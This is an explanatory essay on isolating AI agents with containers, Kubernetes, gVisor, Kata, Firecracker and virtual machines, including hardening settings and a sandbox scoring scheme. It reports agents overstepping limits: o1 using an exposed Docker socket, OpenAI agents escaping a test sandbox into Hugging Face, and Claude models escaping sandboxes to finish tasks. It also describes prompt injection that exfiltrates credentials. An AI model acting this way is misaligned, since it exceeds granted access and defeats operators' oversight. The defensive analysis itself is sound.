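# Are containers, Kubernetes and virtual machines still adequate for AI agents with growing authority and access?

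## What containers, Kubernetes and virtual machines keep apart

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and carries it out by running commands, editing files or calling other services. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a company's billing system. The agent decides it needs a library, downloads it from a public index and runs it, along with a test script it has just written. Nobody has read either piece of code. The agent also holds a token for the company's repository so that it can deliver the repair. The code has to be isolated from the machine it runs on, the other programs on that machine and the rest of the company's systems.

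Most AI agents are isolated in a container, often one of many that a system called Kubernetes manages, or in a virtual machine. The choice depends a good deal on who runs the agent. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), a paper from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that much of the open-source agent software, and much of the tooling on developers' own computers, relies on standard containers for speed and compatibility. The largest model providers typically use stronger isolation.

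### Four controls and one kernel

Every program on a computer depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. To open a file or send data over the network, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of a machine but share its kernel with everything else running on it. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. The virtualization is the part that matters for security, while the packaging lets a developer ship a program with all the files it needs.

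Docker, a widely used tool for building and running containers, restricts what each container can see mainly through namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give each container its own list of processes, network interfaces and file tree, so a process inside cannot name a process outside and therefore has no ordinary way to affect it. Control groups, another kernel feature, limit each container's use of processor time, memory and disk traffic. According to Docker's documentation, they stop a single container from exhausting the machine but do not prevent it from accessing another container's data.

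Two further controls limit what a process can do. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate capabilities, and Docker drops all but a short list of them. Root inside a container therefore cannot, for example, load code into the kernel or attach new file systems. The second control is seccomp, a Linux filter that blocks specific system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls. Docker describes it as "moderately protective"; a stricter filter would break too many ordinary programs.

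These four controls are mature, and the namespace code has run on large numbers of production systems since 2008. Their weakness is that the kernel enforces all of them, using its own records of which namespace each process belongs to, which capabilities it holds and which filter applies to it. An attacker who can make the kernel write where it should not may be able to change those records, or take over a program that already runs with full powers on the host (the machine, with its kernel, on which containers or virtual machines run). The controls would then no longer restrain the attacker, even though all four were still in place. Docker lists incomplete isolation under default settings, combined with a kernel vulnerability, as a primary risk of running containers.

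In spring 2026, a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail made the risk urgent. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, reported in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that the flaw let an ordinary user become root. It was in the kernel's cryptographic interface and affected every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since 2017. The kernel's maintainers had committed a fix on 1 April, but when the flaw became public on 29 April, CERT-EU could find no distribution that had shipped a fixed package. UCLA's security office told staff in *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Copy Fail* that a compromised container could escape to the host. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail vulnerability enables Linux root privilege escalation* (2026) counted millions of Kubernetes clusters among the affected systems.

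Unlike the other controls here, a system-call filter can keep a program from reaching faulty code, though it cannot repair the flaw. For Copy Fail, CERT-EU advised operators to block the cryptographic interface with a filter whether or not they had patched, since the block works even on an unpatched kernel. Docker's default filter now includes it. The same rule would have blocked access to the flaw at any time in the preceding nine years, but nobody had a reason to write it until the flaw was found.

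How often attackers escape from containers is harder to establish than headlines suggest. Depthfirst, a company that sells AI-based security analysis, declared in autumn 2026 that containers "are no longer a security boundary", and Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* repeats the company's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That count covers the whole kernel, on all hardware and in all configurations, so it is a better measure of the maintainers' workload than of the number of ways to escape a container. For example, an attacker can use the vulnerability that prompted the article only with the capability to administer the network, which Docker withholds by default. Old vulnerabilities can still be dangerous, however. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux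 Kernel* (2026) warned in June that attackers were still escaping containers through a flaw in control groups, one of the features that isolate containers, although a fix had existed since 2022.

### A second kernel

A conventional virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel and a broad set of emulated devices. A program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, creates the virtual machine and supplies its devices. Linux hosts usually pair QEMU with KVM. QEMU emulates the disks, network cards and other hardware, and KVM, a component of the host's kernel, gives QEMU access to the processor's virtualization features. The guest is the software inside the virtual machine.

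When the downloaded package in the billing example makes a system call to open a file, the guest's kernel handles it, whereas in a container the host's kernel would. If the package exploits Copy Fail, it becomes root only in the guest, which contains nothing but the guest's own work. The processor also keeps the guest's memory separate. It translates every address the guest uses through a table that only the host can edit, so the guest has no address for memory outside its allotment. Guest code runs directly on the processor, at close to full speed, until it attempts something reserved for the host, such as sending data to a disk. The processor then suspends the guest and hands control to KVM, which passes the request to QEMU if an emulated device has to respond.

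At that last step, code on the host handles untrusted input. QEMU's developers define a virtual machine escape as guest code gaining control of execution on the host, and they identify the emulated devices as the surface that a guest can attack. QEMU's security policy treats the guest as untrusted, so a bug that lets it do real damage counts as a security bug. The policy covers such a bug only when the processor's virtualization features isolate the guest. QEMU can also emulate a processor entirely in software, but its developers tell users not to rely on that mode for isolation.

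CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests of its customers' code, used both containers and virtual machines when Copy Fail appeared, so its response offers a rare side-by-side comparison. Some customers' jobs ran in Docker containers on a shared fleet of Linux machines, where the kernel separated customers from one another. CircleCI had to block the affected component across that whole fleet on the day of disclosure. Other jobs each ran in a virtual machine that belonged to one customer and that CircleCI destroyed when the job ended. Those machines kept running the vulnerable kernel for the time being, and CircleCI did not ask customers to do anything, because the flaw could not carry over from one job to another. This is CircleCI's own account, and no outsider appears to have tested it, but it follows from the design.

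Virtual machines have flaws too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists an escape through KVM among the 2026 flaws that give an attacker root access. In October, Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reported on a flaw in the host's networking code, which still has to process a guest's traffic.

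### What Kubernetes adds, and what it borrows

Companies with thousands of containers use software such as Kubernetes to decide which machine each one runs on. Kubernetes also manages the containers' identities, networking and storage. Its smallest unit is the pod, a group of one or more containers placed together. Pods run on machines called nodes, and the software that directs the whole system is called the control plane.

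For security, Kubernetes adds mainly control over who may do what. A pod deals with the control plane under a service account, an identity meant for software, and role-based access control determines which objects that identity may read or change. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, the project's guide to sharing a cluster between parties who may not trust each other, treats this authorization as the most important isolation in the control plane, for a simple reason: a workload that can edit the other policies can switch them off. Network policies, a separate mechanism, restrict which pods may contact one another. (Kubernetes has "namespaces" as well, which are folders for grouping such objects and have nothing to do with the kernel feature of the same name.)

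By default, every pod in a Kubernetes cluster can talk to every other pod, without encryption. An operator can restrict this traffic with a network policy, but the policy takes effect only if the cluster's networking plugin supports it. The Kubernetes documentation describes a field in a pod's definition for a system-call filter, but *Ensure that the seccomp profile is set to docker/default*, from the security vendor Spectral, says that Kubernetes leaves these filters off by default for historical reasons. A coding agent placed in a cluster with these defaults can therefore immediately try to connect to the company's other services, without first escaping its container.

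Kubernetes does not isolate processes itself. As its *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* explains, a separate program on each node, the container runtime, starts the containers. The runtime relies on the kernel features described above, and a pod's isolation is only as strong as the runtime makes it. An operator can remove most of that isolation by running a container in "privileged" mode, which gives it every Linux capability and overrides any system-call filter its owner has specified. Kubernetes' multi-tenancy guide calls containers a weaker boundary than virtual machines. It notes that the usual advice for untrusted code is to run each pod inside a virtual machine or a user-space kernel (a program that answers a container's system calls itself, so that few of them reach the host). Agent Sandbox, an extension that the project is developing for AI agents, gives each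 agent a stable identity and a workspace that can be suspended and resumed, but isolation still depends on the runtime the operator selects, such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

Scheduling can also make an escape more damaging, because pods from different teams or customers may land on the same node. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-tenancy security*, an attacker who takes over that node can collect every secret and storage volume mounted on it, then use the node's management program to move deeper into the cluster. Operators can reserve nodes for one tenant. This limits what an attacker can collect but doesn't stop them from moving deeper into the cluster, since the nodes still share a control plane.

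### Why agents strain these arrangements

Docker argues that containers can drop capabilities because a typical server program, such as a web application, doesn't need to manage hardware, reconfigure the network or schedule system tasks, which other software around the container handles. This reasoning suits a program that developers wrote, reviewed and packaged before anyone ran it. They know which files it reads and which addresses it contacts, so an administrator can block all other access.

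An agent's needs are harder to list in advance than a conventional program's. It might edit text files one day, then compile a database and attach a debugger the next, choosing the debugger only after reading an error message. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on, reports the argument that static rules designed for predictable environments suit such behaviour poorly. An administrator must either write tight rules that interrupt legitimate work or loosen them and lose much of their benefit.

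Agents also remove a step from the attack. To break out of a web server's container, an intruder must first find a fault in the web application that lets him run his own code. With agents, Marchand and colleagues observe, code execution inside the container is "granted by design", so the container boundary, once a second line of defence, becomes the only one. The closest precedent is build services such as CircleCI, which have run strangers' code for years, often with credentials nearby. CERT-EU put build machines, along with Kubernetes nodes, at the top of its list for urgent attention. But a build job follows a prewritten script and then ends, whereas the Kubernetes developers expect agents to live long, keep their files between tasks and sit idle for hours. Whatever gets into an agent's workspace may therefore stay there.

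Perhaps the least familiar feature is that a single session mixes trusted and untrusted material. To repair the billing system, the agent reads a customer's bug report, the documentation of a package by an unknown author and a few web pages, all in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. The session also holds the token for the repository. Older systems kept a stranger's input and an employee's credentials in different programs, with a defined interface between them.

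### Where the harm comes from

Things can go wrong in such a session for three quite separate reasons. An outsider may place text in the agent's input that makes the agent follow the outsider's instructions, which is called prompt injection: a line in the bug report tells the agent to send the token to some address, and the agent complies. (The outsider can also skip the persuasion and hide hostile code in the package, in which case the agent merely delivers it.)

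An agent may also pursue its assigned task by means nobody approved. Marchand and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2024. During a hacking exercise, the company's o1 model found a Docker control interface that the test's operators had mistakenly left exposed, and used it to start containers and read protected files. No outsider had tampered with the model's instructions. The model also did not need a kernel flaw, because anyone who controls Docker's management process can give a new container access to the host's entire file system.

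Plain error is also a risk, and it requires neither an attacker nor ingenuity. Rashidi observes that "a perfectly aligned model can still execute a dangerous action" if the system around it permits the action. The survey reports that agents under realistic prompting took unrequested but harmlessly meant actions at rates of up to 17.1%. This is the top of a range from the only study of the problem among the 39 papers, so it shows that the behaviour is common enough to plan for but not how often it occurs. None of the access-control papers in the survey addresses the problem.

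These causes call for different remedies in the model and in its instructions. For the platform underneath, it matters more whether the harm required an escape, which means gaining access from inside a container or virtual machine to the host or to other workloads that the isolation was designed to protect. Much of the damage an agent can do requires no escape. If the billing agent follows the planted instruction and sends its token away, the data leaves over a network connection that the agent is allowed to make. If it misunderstands the request and deletes a branch of the repository, the repository's server accepts the deletion because the token is valid. In both cases, the namespaces, filters and second kernel remain intact. CircleCI's reassurance about its virtual machines has the same limit. It said the flaw exposed nothing "beyond the access that your build already has", but a build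 may already have a great deal of access.

Rashidi describes a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that allowed a malicious repository to extract data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before the user had confirmed that the repository was trustworthy. Anthropic has fixed the fault. Running Claude Code in a container would not have prevented the leak if the container also held the keys and had an open network connection.

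An agent's authority is what its credentials, tools and roles permit it to do. Its reach is every system it can contact, including any it could contact by taking over a system it is allowed to use. For example, an agent that may connect only to an internal package server could break into that server and use it to contact other systems. The agent would still be inside its container, but it would have access that nobody granted it. Security engineers increasingly plan for authority and reach separately. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a practitioner's overview, treats isolation of the computing environment as one of seven layers, with separate layers for the network boundary, the protection of data and credentials, and the governance of actions.

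People who run agents disagree about which of these problems deserves the effort. Some think existing platforms suffice if they are properly configured and promptly patched. Others think a shared kernel is the wrong boundary for unreviewed code, and that every agent needs its own kernel. A more pessimistic group thinks even an ordinary virtual machine is too weak against agents that can find and exploit software flaws over many steps with little human help. A fourth group thinks an agent's permissions matter more than how it is isolated, because it is most likely to do damage through access it was given.

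## The view that existing platforms suffice when configured and patched

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment built for the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many security engineers were more surprised by the sandbox's weakness than by the agents' abilities. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek thought an openly available model from 2025 could have done much the same with suitable hacking tools. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). A Georgetown University researcher attributed the incident to OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy", according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*.

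*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) reports that OpenAI had isolated the agents, but they could all reach one shared component that had network access. Any engineer planning for hostile code would have checked that component first. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also treats the attack's individual steps as old, though it considers the speed and autonomy new.

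People who hold this view generalise from such cases, arguing that attackers usually escape a container through a mistake with a known remedy or a flaw with a published fix. The previous section gave an example of each: the exposed Docker control interface that OpenAI's o1 model used, and the control-group flaw that attackers were still exploiting years after its fix. They conclude that operators need to switch on the protections they already have and install patches promptly, and that nobody needs a new kind of platform.

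TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* argues that an escape from a badly built sandbox reveals little, because such a sandbox is easy to leave, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face. The second claim is hard to check, since even the author mostly could not assess OpenAI's sandbox from public disclosures. The author also runs Coder, which sells work environments for developers and agents, and so has a commercial interest in the quality of sandboxes. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* offers something closer to a track record. The security company says none of its own attacking agents has escaped a sandbox with seven independent layers of control, but an outside test would be stronger evidence than a company's account of its own defences.

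### What a hardened container contains

Hardening a container means removing every privilege its work does not require. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the isolation of ordinary containers as "setup dependent" and gives a sample configuration for Docker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives one for Kubernetes. The table combines their main settings with a ban on access to Docker's control socket, prompted by the o1 case.

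| Setting | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| No privileged mode | Use of every Linux capability with no system-call filter |
| No access to the container engine's control socket | Orders to Docker to start another container with the host's files attached |
| No host folders mounted for writing | Planting a file that someone on the host later runs |
| Non-root user, with no way to gain privileges | Administrator's powers inside the container |
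| All Linux capabilities dropped | Reconfiguring the network, attaching file systems and similar tasks |
| Read-only root filesystem | Lasting changes to the container's own programs |
| Default system-call filter, or a stricter one | Access to parts of the kernel that ordinary programs rarely use |
| No service-account token | Requests to the Kubernetes control plane under the pod's identity |
| Limits on memory, processor time and number of processes | Starving other workloads on the machine |
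| No network except through a proxy | Contact with addresses the operator has not approved |

Kubernetes can do some of these checks automatically. Its built-in restricted Pod Security Standard rejects privileged pods and pods that mount the host's folders, which Podala Narasimha calls the most direct routes from a compromised pod to its node. Operators still have to turn off automatic delivery of the service-account token for any pod that does not need to access the control plane.

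The rule about host folders is easy to underestimate, because a shared folder can carry code out of the container. Suppose the developer in the billing example mounts the project folder so that the agent can edit it. The agent, or a hostile package it has installed, can add a Git hook, which is a script that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit. When the developer next commits from her own computer, the script runs there with her privileges. This attack doesn't require a kernel flaw, and deleting the container does not remove the script. Anthropic suggests an overlay filesystem, which puts the agent's changes in a separate layer that a person can inspect and then apply or discard. Mounting the folder read-only also prevents the attack, but the agent can still read the folder's contents, which may include passwords or keys. Anthropic lists ten kinds of file that commonly hold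 them.

Anthropic's network arrangement lets the agent use credentials without seeing them. The container has no outside network connection, only a socket to a proxy on the host. The proxy blocks requests to addresses that are not on its allowlist, logs the traffic and adds the credentials to outgoing requests. Anthropic warns that the agent can still send data to any address on the allowlist.

### Virtual machines need configuring too

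The same argument applies to virtual machines, which Anthropic says are not automatically more secure than the alternatives. QEMU's developers will defend only configurations that use the processor's virtualization features and, now, a supported machine type, meaning the model of computer that QEMU imitates. The only supported type for 64-bit Arm chips is "virt"; those for x86 chips include "microvm". The documentation says that any other type "should not be considered to be providing guest isolation", even when it runs on KVM.

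The developers added the list in late 2025. QEMU's *docs/system/security*, the note that accompanied the change, explains that much of QEMU's code is old and was written without malicious guests in mind, and that the project lacks the resources "to audit, fix and defend it". Without a list, adding KVM support to an obscure old circuit board would have committed the developers to defending it against attack. A user who picks an unlisted type therefore gets a virtual machine that looks and runs like any other but that QEMU's developers do not offer as a security boundary. In summer 2026 Berrangé began to record, in a further documentation change titled *docs*, scenarios that the project has decided not to treat as security issues.

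Besides choosing a supported type, operators have to confine the QEMU process, because a guest that takes it over can do whatever the process can do. QEMU's *Security* tells them to run it as an unprivileged user and to restrict it with the same kernel features that confine containers, including namespaces and a system-call filter. Ideally the process can open only the guest's own disk image, which leaves little for an attacker to gain. An attacker who escapes into the process always gains the ability to make system calls to the host's kernel, however, because QEMU needs to make them and the guest cannot do so directly. QEMU's monitor console, like Docker's control socket, can be used to open files on the host and start programs there, and the developers say that only trusted management software or users should have access to it.

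### Scoring a sandbox

If configuration matters this much, buyers and operators need a way to compare configurations. The word "sandboxed" is too vague for this, since some teams use it for a Docker container and others for a microVM, a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few emulated devices. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026 and still open for community review, proposes a scoring scheme that divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the computing environment, resource limits, the filesystem boundary, the network boundary, credential handling, control over actions, and logging.

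Each layer receives two numbers. Strength runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the restriction.
- 1: the program inside can ignore it, as with a setting that merely asks programs to use a proxy.
- 2: separate software enforces it and the program cannot get around it, but an operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: the thing to be protected is absent from the sandbox, or the processor's virtualization features stand in between.

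Granularity is scored from 0 to 3, where 1 is an on-off switch, 2 is a list of what is allowed or blocked, and 3 is a set of rules that depend on the content of each request. The detailed rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* sensibly prevent a layer that relies on the container's or virtual machine's boundary from scoring higher for strength than the boundary itself.

The example below compares two containers for a coding agent. The plain container has Docker's default protections, write access to the project folder, an open network, no resource limits and an API key in an environment variable. The hardened container follows Anthropic's sample. The author worked out the scores from the published rules, not by testing running containers. In each score, the number before the decimal point rates strength and the number after it rates granularity.

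| Layer | Plain | Hardened | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing environment | 2.1 | 2.1 | Both share the host's kernel |
| Resource limits | 0.0 | 3.2 | The host's kernel enforces the hardened container's limits |
| Filesystem | 2.2 | 2.2 | Both see only chosen folders; the cap holds both at 2 |
| Network | 0.0 | 2.2 | A proxy allows only listed addresses |
| Credentials | 1.1 | 4.3 | The proxy keeps the key out of the hardened container |
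| Control over actions | – | – | Neither judges what the agent does with its access |
| Logging | 1.1 | 1.1 | A traffic log falls short of the record of every command needed for a 2 |

The scheme then uses the layer scores to rate how fully each of seven threats is addressed. Data theft counts as addressed if the filesystem, network and credential layers all have a strength of at least 2, a test that only the hardened container meets. The hardened container also fully addresses the spread of an attack to other systems and the exhaustion of the host's resources, both of which the plain container addresses only in part.

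Escape is hard to score because the rules conflict on how strong a container is. In the table of mechanisms, any container with a system-call filter gets a 3, which would include both of these. Under the guidance on ambiguous products, a 3 is reserved for something stronger, such as gVisor. The scores above use the lower figure, following the rules' advice for cases of doubt. At that figure the hardened container is only partly defended against escape, while at 3 it would count as fully defended. On either reading, hardening does not change the score for the computing environment.

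Other results deserve some caution. The two containers have equal filesystem scores, although only one can plant a Git hook in the developer's project. The 4 for credentials assumes that an escape would not reach the proxy, which is doubtful when the proxy runs on the same host. The TechRadar article favors the scheme but notes that nearly all its published product scores come from documentation, without hands-on testing. georgebuilds supplies a program that tests a sandbox from inside, which could replace some of the guesswork. The article also notes that no layer covers the response to a containment failure, such as an automatic shutdown or a change of credentials, and that the logging score does not measure how soon a person hears about a problem.

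### Why correct configuration is rare

The obvious objection to this view is that many organizations don't run these platforms competently. OpenAI builds the models and knew it was testing their ability to hack, yet it used a sandbox that critics call elementary. If Ptacek is right about that sandbox, a small company adding an agent to its billing system is unlikely to do better. georgebuilds says the most common setup today is a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials inside. That claim isn't based on a survey, but the scheme's scores include one example. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in microVMs, gets a 4 for isolation and a 1 for credentials because the agent can read its keys.

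Some of this is due to Kubernetes' defaults, which leave the pod network open and system calls unfiltered. A team that installs an agent in an afternoon gets those defaults.

A harder problem is that the agent's work can require loosening the hardened configuration. Anthropic's sample configuration suits an agent that reads code and reports on it. The project folder is read-only, and programs stored in the two temporary folders cannot run. The billing agent has to edit the project, download a library, and compile and run a test, so somebody has to provide a writable folder, allow programs to run from it and add a package index to the proxy's list. Each change is reasonable, but each restores some of the access that hardening removed. The agent's next task may need different exceptions.

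Omissions in configuration become more dangerous as agents become more capable. Anthropic reports that its stronger models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody had written down. Its engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. An administrator could once leave a harmless-looking gap open for years because exploiting it took a skilled person with a reason to try, but an agent stuck on a task has a reason to try and may have the skill.

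Defenders of the existing platforms can fairly answer that these mistakes call for better defaults and tools, which would cost less than replacing the platforms. Kubernetes already has a restricted policy that could be one such default. If agent platforms shipped with it switched on, people would have to act deliberately to make most of the mistakes described in this section.

### Unknown flaws, and the hope of running out of them

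Even perfectly configured containers share a kernel, and Podala Narasimha points out that one kernel flaw is enough for an escape. An operator who had applied every measure in the hardening table, using Docker's default filter, would still have been exposed to Copy Fail on the day it became public, with no packaged fix to install. Hardening would have kept credentials out of the container, leaving the attacker less to steal before escaping, but it could not have guaranteed that the attacker stayed inside.

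Some who defend existing platforms accept that a sandbox can fail and plan for it. Horatau notes that the designers of modern browsers assume an attacker will eventually defeat the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring behind it. This is sound practice, but those who adopt it for containers can no longer claim that a configured and patched container is a sufficient boundary by itself.

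A more ambitious answer is that defenders can eventually find and fix all the unknown flaws, leaving even a very capable attacker none to exploit. Any given version of a program contains a limited number of vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in its logic. A model that can find these mistakes for an attacker can also find them for the maintainers, who can search first and protect every user with a single repair. AI companies could use each new model to search the most widely used kernels and virtual machine software before releasing it, and report the flaws to the maintainers. By the time the next generation of models arrived, maintainers would have fixed the flaws that earlier models could detect. For small and critical components, they could go further and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires.

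The logic holds for a program that doesn't change, but Linux developers constantly add code, and new code, including code that AI models write, brings new mistakes. After a flaw is found, somebody must also confirm the report, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and install it on the machines that need it. With Copy Fail, the repair was installed too late. QEMU's developers say they lack the resources to defend their older code, and a longer list of flaws wouldn't help them unless models also did most of the repairs. Attackers have an easier task because they need only one flaw that works.

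The argument is therefore more convincing for a small, slowly changing program with well-funded maintainers than for an entire operating system kernel. It also describes a state that may arrive after some years of finding and fixing flaws, but operators have to decide where to run agents today, while the number of flaws remaining in the kernel is unknown.

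## The view that every agent needs its own kernel

Some engineers want a second kernel between an agent and the host because nobody knows how many flaws remain in the Linux kernel. Docker's default filter still allows a program more than 250 system calls, and each one runs code in the kernel that protects the host and every other workload on it. Developers accepted that exposure for software they had reviewed, but these engineers consider it too great for code that an agent has just downloaded or written.

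The proposal requires changing only the program that starts the container. A container image is still a convenient way to ship an agent with its tools, and Kubernetes still assigns it to a machine.

### Who wants a second kernel, and for which agents

Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether a model can break out of a container. They assumed that the container is the agent's only barrier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the institutions behind the benchmark, matches isolation to risk in its own tools for testing models. It offers a Docker plugin for getting started, a Kubernetes plugin for more complex environments and a virtual machine plugin for high-risk evaluations.

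The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. On 20 August 2026, prompted by several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorized actions, it published interim advice telling organizations always to run agents in a "robust sandbox" (quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*). According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that those layers work. Its scale for isolating the computing environment ranges from running the agent alongside other workloads with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. For the riskiest work, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment with every tool downloaded in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls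 for Agentic AI Systems* adds that operators should, where possible, separate the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model.

None of these accounts includes a rule that every agent must have its own kernel. The NCSC wants only that isolation grow stronger as an agent gains autonomy and its mistakes do more damage. Still, its older advice shows why agents are an awkward fit for containers. One aim of its 2024 guidance on using containers securely, as summarised by LexisNexis (2024), is to make sure that container images include only trusted software. An agent that installs packages as it works can't meet that condition.

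The Kubernetes project treats kernel isolation as a requirement for running untrusted code from several tenants. At a panel reported by Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts the Kata Containers project, one speaker argued that operators should sandbox every workload on infrastructure they don't fully trust, whether or not AI is involved, and that nobody ever fully trusts their infrastructure. The panel favoured virtual machines, with Kata as the tool. CrowdStrike already runs each of its agents in a dedicated virtual machine and never on a shared host. Docker, the company that made containers popular, now sells virtual machines for agents.

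Several of these organizations make or sell the technology they recommend, and few of them think literally every agent needs its own kernel. Adam the Automator, a technical tutorial site, says an agent doesn't need a virtual machine if it only executes code its operator controls. The billing agent no longer meets that condition once it downloads a library.

### Opening a file in four designs

Suppose the agent's test script opens a file of sample invoices. In every design, the script makes the same system call, passing a path to get a handle for reading the file. The designs differ in which code processes that call.

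| Design | Code that answers the call | What an attacker must break to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, an ordinary program on the host | gVisor's kernel, then the host's kernel through a much narrower opening |
| Kata pod or Firecracker microVM | The guest's kernel | The guest's kernel, then either KVM or a host program and the confinement around it |
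| Conventional virtual machine | The guest's kernel | The guest's kernel, then either KVM or one of many emulated devices and any confinement the operator has added |

When a script in a plain container opens a file, the host's kernel looks up the path in the container's file tree, checks the script's permissions, finds the file on disk and returns a handle. This code has full power over the host, and it processes input that the script supplies. An attacker needs one exploitable flaw in these steps or in any other system call the script may make.

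**gVisor** puts a user-space kernel called the Sentry, written in Go, between the script and the host's kernel. The Sentry has its own versions of Linux's file handling, process lists, memory management and networking. When the script tries to open the invoice file, the call still enters the host's kernel, but in gVisor's default mode a filter there diverts it to the Sentry, which looks up the path and checks the permissions itself.

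The file's contents are still on the host's disk, and gVisor uses a separate process called the Gofer to provide access to them. In the original design, the Sentry could not open any file on the host. The Gofer, which could access only the container's folders, opened each file at the Sentry's request and passed back a handle. To improve speed, the Gofer in newer versions normally gives the Sentry handles to the container's folders at the start. The Sentry then opens files beneath them directly, which requires a somewhat looser filter.

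gVisor applies a system-call filter to both the Sentry and the Gofer. This filter can be far stricter than Docker's default, which has to suit almost any program, because it covers only two programs whose needs gVisor's developers know. Rules this strict would hamper an unpredictable agent if they applied to it directly, but gVisor applies them to a predictable program between the agent and the host's kernel.

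To reach the host, an attacker usually has to take over the Sentry and then find a second flaw, in the host's kernel, that the few permitted calls can trigger. Copy Fail would not have worked for the second step, because the Sentry doesn't need the kernel's cryptographic interface and its filter doesn't allow it. The Sentry is also harder to take over because it is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs. Perot and Chen (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* that administrator powers inside the container apply only inside gVisor and grant nothing on the host. They run one agent as root and give another container every Linux capability.

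**Kata Containers** runs each pod in its own lightweight virtual machine. When Kubernetes requests a pod, Kata starts a virtual machine with a small guest kernel, and a management program inside it starts the pod's containers. Those containers share the guest kernel, but no other pod uses it. The script's call goes to this guest kernel. In a common arrangement, the container's files are on the host, so the guest kernel sends a request through a virtual shared-folder device to a helper on the host, which opens the real file.

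An ordinary program inside the guest can't operate the virtual devices directly, so an attacker generally takes over the guest's kernel first. Copy Fail would have been enough for that. The attacker then needs a different flaw, in the file helper, the virtual machine monitor or KVM. Kata can use several monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker, so a buyer can't tell from the name "Kata" alone how many devices a guest can attack.

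**Firecracker** is a monitor that Amazon Web Services built for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. Its basic devices are a network card, a disk, a direct channel to the host, a text console and a rudimentary keyboard controller used only to let the guest shut down. Later versions have added a few more, but still no graphics card or USB. Firecracker is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

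Firecracker has no shared-folder device, so the invoice file has to be on a virtual disk, where the guest's kernel finds it using its own filesystem code. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise the guest requests numbered blocks, and Firecracker reads them from a disk-image file. The host never interprets the path the script supplied, so the requests an attacker could tamper with are much simpler.

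Firecracker's designers also planned for an attacker taking over the monitor itself. A companion program, the jailer, starts Firecracker as an unprivileged user, in its own namespaces and control groups, with access only to the files it needs. Firecracker then applies a system-call filter to itself. The attacker would therefore still have to escape from something much like a hardened container. Exploiting a flaw in KVM would bypass this confinement, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

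In a **conventional virtual machine**, the file takes almost the same route as in Firecracker. The guest's kernel finds it on a virtual disk, and QEMU fetches the blocks. The extra exposure comes from hardware that the script never uses, such as the graphics cards, USB controllers, sound cards and decades of older equipment that QEMU can emulate. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel may probe every device the operator has attached. The operator also has to confine the QEMU process, which the jailer does for Firecracker. Edera, which sells a competing product, points out that QEMU and Firecracker guests face the same KVM interface in the host's kernel.

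### How Kubernetes hands over the isolation

A company with a Kubernetes cluster can adopt gVisor or Kata without rebuilding its containers. An administrator installs the runtime on some nodes and creates a RuntimeClass, a named entry that specifies which runtime to use. Pods that need the runtime include that name in their definitions, and the RuntimeClass can also direct them to the nodes where it is installed. A pod without a RuntimeClass gets the node's default runtime, which on most clusters starts an ordinary container on the shared kernel. akingscote prefers to combine Kubernetes with gVisor in this way and add monitoring throughout, though he thinks teams that test agents' hacking skills should build their own system.

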